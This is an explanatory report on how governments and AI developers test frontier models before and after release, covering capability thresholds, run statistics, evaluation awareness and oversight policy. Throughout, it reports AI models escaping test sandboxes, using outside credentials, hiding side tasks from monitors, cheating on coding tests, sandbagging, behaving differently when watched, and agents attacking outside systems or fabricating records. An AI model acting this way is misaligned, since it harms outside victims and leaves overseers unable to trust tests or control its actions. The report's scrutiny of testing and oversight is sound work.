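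AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI published the results on 1 December, after sharing them with the prime minister. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, with extra checks for users who wanted wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*).

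The main public response was a warning to defenders from the NCSC, which advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh expected open-weight models to reach the same level during 2027. That fits AISI's finding in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber capability, although AISI warned that they might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

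### Clearances and political control

The best reason for governments to test these models is that some tests require classified information, which few people at AI companies or private testing firms are cleared to see. Government testers also don't rely on developers for their income. Private evaluators are in a weaker position because AI companies can limit their access or stop using them, as AP points out.

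People outside government can also hold security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres partly because they already have secure facilities. AISI has shown that governments can publish useful results without revealing everything about a test. It built its hardest range with a private company and published the success rates, the costs and its own configuration error. Some scores may need to stay secret, since a hostile state could use a high score on the NSA's benchmark to decide which model to steal, but that would not justify withholding every assessment, including those from unclassified tests.

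Critics of closer White House control over CAISI worry that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Officials have halted CAISI's reports and had it remove an announcement, but no public evidence shows that they altered a finding. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change to unpublished findings. Officials could also press CAISI for findings that harm a company, and outsiders cannot rule that out in Anthropic's case without seeing CAISI's assessment of Fable 5.

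Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and leaves decisions to the president's officials. He thinks this draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testers have if companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. The Accord does not settle this question, because it gives CAISSI no role.

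Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the White House was closely involved in deciding how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and a testing body without contact with the people who make such decisions may achieve little. But officials can see findings early without blocking publication. AISI, for example, shared its Zero Energy results with the prime minister and then published them.

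AISI is not independent of politicians either. It belongs to a government department, and ministers could presumably order it to stop publishing. Its regular publication offers some protection, because people would notice if it stopped. But in the American case, members of Congress noticed and began asking questions in August, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November. A legal duty to publish would protect the findings better than custom does, provided officials could withhold only the details that could help an attacker.

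## How Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have far longer to test their own models than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each company also decides in advance which results would count as dangerous, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework.

Both policies work in roughly the same way. The company describes in words a dangerous level of capability, called a threshold. It picks tests that bear on the threshold, judges from the results whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if so. It then publishes a summary called a system card. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the principle an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, stricter safeguards must follow. Two models released in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus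 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, went through the whole process.

### The thresholds

For chemical and biological weapons, both companies separate known weapons from new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers help with making novel weapons, which takes much rarer expertise. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people.

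Both companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because a model that could replace a developer's researchers might produce its successors faster than anyone could test them. OpenAI has cyber thresholds too. The table shows the results from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Risk | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
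| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | CB-1: reached, as a precaution | High: reached, as a precaution |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: not reached | Critical: not reached |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the published summary | Critical: reached |
| Acceleration of AI research | Not reached | High: not reached |

### How testers measure biological risk

Testers can't let someone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they test the skills the person would need. OpenAI believes laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially the tacit knowledge that people gain by doing experiments and seldom write down. Many of its questions therefore describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask the model what to fix.

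Experts write these questions, and other experts answer them to provide a human score for comparison. OpenAI gave Astra four such tests. On three, the threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. On the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
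|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column shows the highest score Astra might have achieved, with every refusal counted as a correct answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, this moved Astra from well below the threshold to above it. Astra passed three of the four tests by this measure, and OpenAI treated it as High.

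OpenAI acknowledges some of the limits of these tests. It may retire two of the three that Astra passed, because models now score so high that the results show little about further progress. The human comparison can also rest on a small number of people. Only 12 scientists set the standard for the unpublished protocols, so a slightly different group could have moved the threshold.

Correctly answering a question about one failed experiment is also very different from doing months of laboratory work. Longer tasks resemble that work somewhat more closely. Anthropic included long-form virology tasks and trials of planning how to acquire a weapon when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, asked Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with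 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

To test for its Critical level, OpenAI used unpublished laboratory results, so that Astra could not have memorised the answers. In one test, the model predicted how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying a protein from 35 mammals. The best version of Astra scored 0.45, far below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says it found this threshold hard to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

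The most direct evidence comes from laboratory trials in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a language model, then compare how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use synthetic biology, a field whose methods can be used for both medicine and weapons. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

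In the trial of 153 participants, 5.2% of those with a model completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one. If the two groups were about equal in size, these figures represent four and five people. The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

This result is a reason not to read too much into written tests. Frontier models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet novices who used models did no better at completing the work. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and Astra and Opus 5.5 are far more capable. Trials with people take months to run and analyse, so their results usually apply to models that developers have already replaced. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its view that Astra is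 High.

### The judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold as a precaution, without proving that it had. It found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones it had treated the same way. Writing about Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model passed this threshold. Because of the CB-1 label, Opus 5.5 runs with the company's ASL-3 protections, including its weapons classifiers.

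Across Anthropic's CB-2 tests, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's decision depended heavily on expert red-teamers, who tested what the model could contribute to a novel weapons project. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on the abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

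That conclusion is reasonable for a team that lacks an expert and wants the model to replace one, but it is less reassuring for a team whose experts could catch the errors and still save time. Outsiders also have trouble checking it, because weeks of expert judgement are harder to repeat than an automated test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations.

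Anthropic seems to see the line as uncertain too. It gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone would call for, limiting access to research skills that could be used for good or harm. In June, its system card *Claude Fable 5* had described the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models.

To test whether Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research, Anthropic gave it engineering problems that the company's staff had already solved. The model scored 55.8%, and Anthropic would expect about 85% from one that could replace its research staff. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's tests produced consistent findings. OpenAI built a similar test from 41 bugs in its own research experiments. Astra solved 78% of them, a result OpenAI still placed below its High threshold.

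Anthropic also rates alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. The rating is an overall judgement rather than a test score. Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" in July. In August it raised its general estimate to "low", because the incidents in which models broke out of cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It gave Opus 5.5 the same "low" rating.

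Some of the evidence for that rating is encouraging. In scenarios designed to tempt the model out of a closed test environment, Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Each time, it only read information behind a weak barrier, and it reported doing so. Another test checked whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. The monitor almost always caught it when given access to its reasoning, the step-by-step thinking the model writes out before acting. With the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one version of the test. Anthropic reads its models' reasoning when it monitors them, so the "low" rating depends on that reasoning remaining readable and honest.

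### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

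On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first model to reach Critical.

One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but recall from training may have helped. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

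OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran its own code, though the experts later found this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and took control within 12 hours.

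Irregular, an outside security company, found less cause for alarm when it tested Astra on 226 challenges with real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet its definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but it chose the more cautious reading.

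OpenAI could still release Astra under the Critical label, but it had to strengthen its safeguards during development as well as at launch. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before most staff could use it. For outside users, it added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be acting without authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The launch began two days after the Critical designation.

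OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders whose identity it has verified. In OpenAI's test, standard Astra completes 2.4% of requests for code that proves a flaw is exploitable, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completes 92%.

OpenAI was also confident about Astra's alignment. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, it gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. But AISI used different simulations and found that Astra often attacked targets it had no instructions to attack. On 9 September, before AISI published its findings, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not prove a model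 is reliable in every setting.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release, according to Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A developer had stopped a release because of its own alignment evaluation, although no law required it to. Giving up a planned launch in a competitive market is better evidence of good faith than a written policy. The reason also matters, because a developer can add filters or restrict access if a model is merely too capable, as OpenAI had done with Astra. But checking customers' identities won't help if a model ignores its instructions, since it may misuse whatever access a legitimate customer gives it.

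But OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and it had just disclosed that other agents had interacted unexpectedly with government websites. Another release that went wrong would have been very damaging. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It is uncertain whether a company would make the same choice if it were losing customers and nobody outside was watching.

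### The developer as its own examiner

The developer, which has a financial interest in the result, also writes the threshold and may change it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, describes one such change in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which Anthropic called a clarification. The earlier description of CB-2 focused on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new description, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

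ConductAtlas found the change in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged it to be below CB-2, while acknowledging that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the earlier wording, that might have met the threshold. Anthropic may well have wanted a more precise definition, because "assisting" a team could mean many things. But the company appears to have raised the threshold just before a difficult case, and it needed nobody else's agreement to do so.

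Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on, but this change lets Anthropic continue when competition is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. He described the new policy's fundamental principle as flexibility.

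The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which weigh risks against benefits. In one that discusses Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counts the benefits of its own position as a frontier AI company. Those benefits may be real, but few companies would conclude that their own existence does more harm than good.

Developers can reply that they are better placed than anyone else to run the tests, because they have the most access to the model and many of the people who understand it best. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards while they searched for jailbreaks, which made weaknesses easier to find. One part of that search used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Only the developers could have built tests from their own researchers' bugs. Both companies have also published results against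 their own interest, such as Astra's Critical label and Anthropic's higher estimate of alignment risk.

This is a good argument for having developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them alone interpret the results. Even sincere testers can fall behind. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier release, thezvi thought that Anthropic had made the right decision but that its process was breaking down and might not get the next ones right. Developers can share their access with outsiders, as they did with METR, SecureBio and Irregular, but those organisations provided evidence and the companies still made the decisions.

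OpenAI has proposed a stricter procedure, in which developers would have to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous facilities already prepare them. The developer would have to show that the system is safe, so a lack of good evidence would be a reason to stop. Under a threshold policy, a developer adds safeguards once its tests suggest a danger, so a dangerous model can get through if the tests are poor.

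A safety case would also apply earlier than a pre-release test. Models can do damage while they are still in training, and for this reason OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It restarted one large run only on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI both set those requirements and decided that it had met them. A safety case would remove this conflict of interest only if someone outside the company had the power to reject it.

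## What a test result can and cannot show

Reviewers of a safety case have to decide how much a good test result proves. A pass before release is limited evidence, even when everyone involved is honest. Testers can make only a finite number of attempts with the tools they have, and the model may recognise that the test environment is artificial. Testing can also cause harm, as several developers found in 2026.

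### How many runs are enough

Suppose testers tell a model to break into a simulated network ten times, and it fails every time. It may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt will fail *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 26% and *n* is 10, that comes to about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out only the rates that would make the result less likely than that, so ten failures are compatible with any true success rate up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). A tighter bound takes many more runs:

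| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that misbehaved in only 1% of its tasks would still misbehave 10,000 times a day if it carried out a million daily tasks.

A few successes in a small number of runs leave a wide range of possible true success rates. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on one of AISI's simulated networks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The range would narrow to 21–40% with 30 successes in 100 runs, and to 27–33% with 300 in 1,000.

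Automated runs are often cheap enough to repeat. A full run on that network with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. Trials with people are much harder to enlarge.

More runs reduce only the error that comes from chance. Three hundred attempts at one task show how a model does on that task, so testers also need varied tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most of them had no solution inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. That drop is far too large to be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, but its difference from Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which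 is too small to show which of the two is more reliable.

### Elicitation and the 30-day window

A score also depends on elicitation, or how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Testers can write better instructions, give the model more time and computing power, or improve the harness, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. With a poor harness, the model may fail at something it could do with a better one. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, for example, teams reported significant operational problems that did not necessarily come from the model itself, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

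A model that fails a test can sometimes succeed with more time or more attempts. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections in OpenAI's test, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

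The June order gives the government at most 30 days (720 hours) with a model, while attackers have no deadline after its release. Testers can run many copies at once, but to improve the harness based on how the model failed, they have to finish one round before starting the next. On AISI's hardest network, Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. At that pace, testers working around the clock could complete 16 rounds, with no time left for analysis or other tests.

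Developers could make the testing window more useful by sharing what they have learned about getting the best from a model. OpenAI did some of this when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It supplied a version of the model without the usual safeguards and a guide to setting up its own harness.

### Three estimates for one model

METR could not settle on a score for Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

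Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
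| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model. METR (2026) considered none of them robust.

The right way to score cheating depends partly on what the tester wants to know. An employer who needs honest engineering work should count it as failure. Someone worried about misuse might not, because finding a flaw in a test takes some of the same skill as hacking. But counting every cheat as a success credits the model with solving problems it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

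METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on scores from OpenAI makes it less independent. Readers can at least see METR's scoring choice and dispute it.

### When a model recognises the test

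Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Clues may include inconsistent replies from simulated tools or an obstacle that looks planted. If a model then behaves differently, its test result is a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

OpenAI researchers published the most recent direct comparison of test results and real-world behaviour on 3 November 2026. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether models respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

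All six models did worse in test cases than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though many people would expect the opposite. The researchers attribute this to models often misjudging what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers cautioned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

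A model can behave better when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested a single task over a few days and calls the work very tentative.

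Testers can't apply a standard correction, because a model's awareness of being tested can make it look better or worse. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment* that models with higher scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in real use.

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changes little when its output states that it is being tested. But Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that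 the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the results.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

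Capability tests face a related risk called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says a model might do this on a person's instructions or of its own accord, for instance to improve its chances of deployment. The report treats sandbagging as a possibility that testers must consider, and a low score alone can't rule it out.

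More realistic tests would help. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool, built by researchers including two from AISI, for finding out which tests are easiest for models to spot. Realism has to keep improving, though, since a newer model may detect a test that its predecessor missed. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults than Sol, because they might have learned to hide them. It said that testing before release could not settle the question without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

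### Harm during evaluations

A release review doesn't protect outsiders from harm a model does before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A release review would not have applied to these agents, because it governs access by outside users and they were working inside OpenAI.

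Other developers had similar failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half reached an outside party. The article's author puts the true total above 80, but that is his own count, and he is an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services.

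Anthropic mainly blamed operational mistakes. Its test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Evaluation awareness makes such a mistake more dangerous, because a model that mistakes a real company for part of a test has less reason to hold back.

Some victims waited a long time to hear about the incidents. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not notice for 72 days.

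Government testers face the same hazard. AISI, which has run some tests with live internet access, published its own incident report in 2026. Cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders, but it also makes the test less like real use and easier for the model to recognise.

### The practices of 16 October

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies aimed them particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

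The document introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for superintelligence) for an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction, and these compromise the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The AI system itself causes an SI control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks a computer system.

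The agencies ask operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Before a run, an operator should assess the risks, give the agent only the access it needs, and restrict its network connections to an approved list. The operator should also test these controls and have independent outsiders assess them. Senior leaders should approve the risk before the run begins.

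During the run, the operator should monitor the agent's reasoning and actions, as well as the computers and network around it. The agent must not be able to interfere with the monitoring. National Law Review notes that operators should treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitors.

If something goes wrong, the operator should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and keep the logs and model weights that investigators will need. It should restart the agents only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet its legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA.

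These practices address the causes of the summer's incidents more directly than the Accord does. Checking connections against an approved list before the run should have exposed Anthropic's live internet connection. But the developer's own leaders still decide whether the risk is acceptable, and no agency can penalise them for ignoring the document. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give them some force in lawsuits.

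TechRadar's author complains that the guidance is written for developers and neglects their victims. He also objects to its definition of an incident, which excludes cases where an attacker hijacks an agent with malicious instructions. The exclusion makes sense for studying whether agents exceed their instructions on their own, but a hijacked agent can do just as much damage.

### Getting better evidence

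The cheapest improvement is to run each test more times, on more varied tasks, and to publish the number of runs and the range of uncertainty with the score. METR's intervals for Sol are very wide, but readers learn more from them than they would from a single figure.

Independent replication can catch mistakes that more runs of the same test would only repeat. AISI's simulations, for example, showed behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own test had not. But the second team must actually be independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

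Incidents can be hard to reproduce too, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this problem, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Detailed logs let a second team study an incident even if they can't reproduce it.

Developers should also test a model before their own staff use it widely, starting with short, tightly contained runs. Such testing would protect outsiders sooner than a release review would, although even the first test needs effective containment.

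After release, testers should repeat the tests whenever the model or its safeguards change. Thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. Outsiders could check that claim by repeating their attacks on the new version. CAISI's agreements already allow it to test models after deployment (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

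Monitoring real use can reveal failures too rare for any test to find. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is more than most testers will attempt, but a popular product may handle that many tasks in minutes. Monitors can still miss things, and OpenAI points out that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. It therefore also uses AI agents that search for misbehaviour by repeatedly changing a task and watching the response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

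Monitoring methods are less settled than testing methods. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment and heard repeated calls for more guidance, including on how to study systems in the field and track incidents. Monitoring is also less useful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them when it finds a problem.

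## The American AI Security Act and other federal bills

By early December 2026, no US federal law required a developer to let anyone test a frontier model before releasing it. Members of Congress had proposed several ways to change that. The American AI Security Act is the closest to a compulsory version of the June order. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce theirs again.

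Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that deals with the NSA. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), which his office published the day Trump signed the June order, he called it a step in the right direction but complained that "its purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". In a passage reproduced by Capitol Releases, he added that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed good actors would work with the government unprompted, but that the country could not trust every developer to do so.

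### How the review would work

The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says the bill is aimed at the most powerful models, but neither article gives a threshold for coverage. Agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, so developers would probably know more about the threshold than they do under the classified benchmark.

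The review would have four steps:

1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA full access to it, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it.
2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review once, by another 30 days.
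3. The developer generally has to implement the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
4. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Unlike the June order, the bill requires developers to share their own test results, so the NSA would not have to use much of its 30 days rediscovering how to get a model to perform at its best.

A developer would also have to get a new review before deploying a substantially modified model. A developer could loosen its filters considerably without a review if only retraining counted as a substantial modification, but the NSA could receive a new submission every few weeks if every change to a filter counted.

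The listed risks do not include a model ignoring its instructions, the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Gottheimer and Lawler have a separate proposal for that problem, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop national standards for the control of AI agents (CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*). It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes a developer's internal use of a model. If it doesn't, the review would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

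### The longest delay, and several models at once

A single review could last up to 60 days, twice the maximum under the June order. The total delay could be longer, because the reported terms set no time limit for implementing the recommendations. The changes might also count as a substantial modification and require another review. If a developer spent three weeks retraining a model after a 60-day review and then faced another full review, the model's release would be delayed by 141 days. Commerce could prevent this by exempting changes that the NSA had asked for.

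A 60-day review would be slightly longer than the 56 days between OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.6 and the start of the GPT-6 Astra rollout. OpenAI might still have released as many models, since it could have developed the next one while the NSA examined the last, but each would have reached customers up to two months later.

The NSA would often be reviewing several models at once. If covered models arrived at the pace Neil Chilson counted before the June order, six in three months, it would have an average of two at a time with 30-day reviews and four with 60-day reviews. An extension would give reviewers more time for a model but would not reduce their workload.

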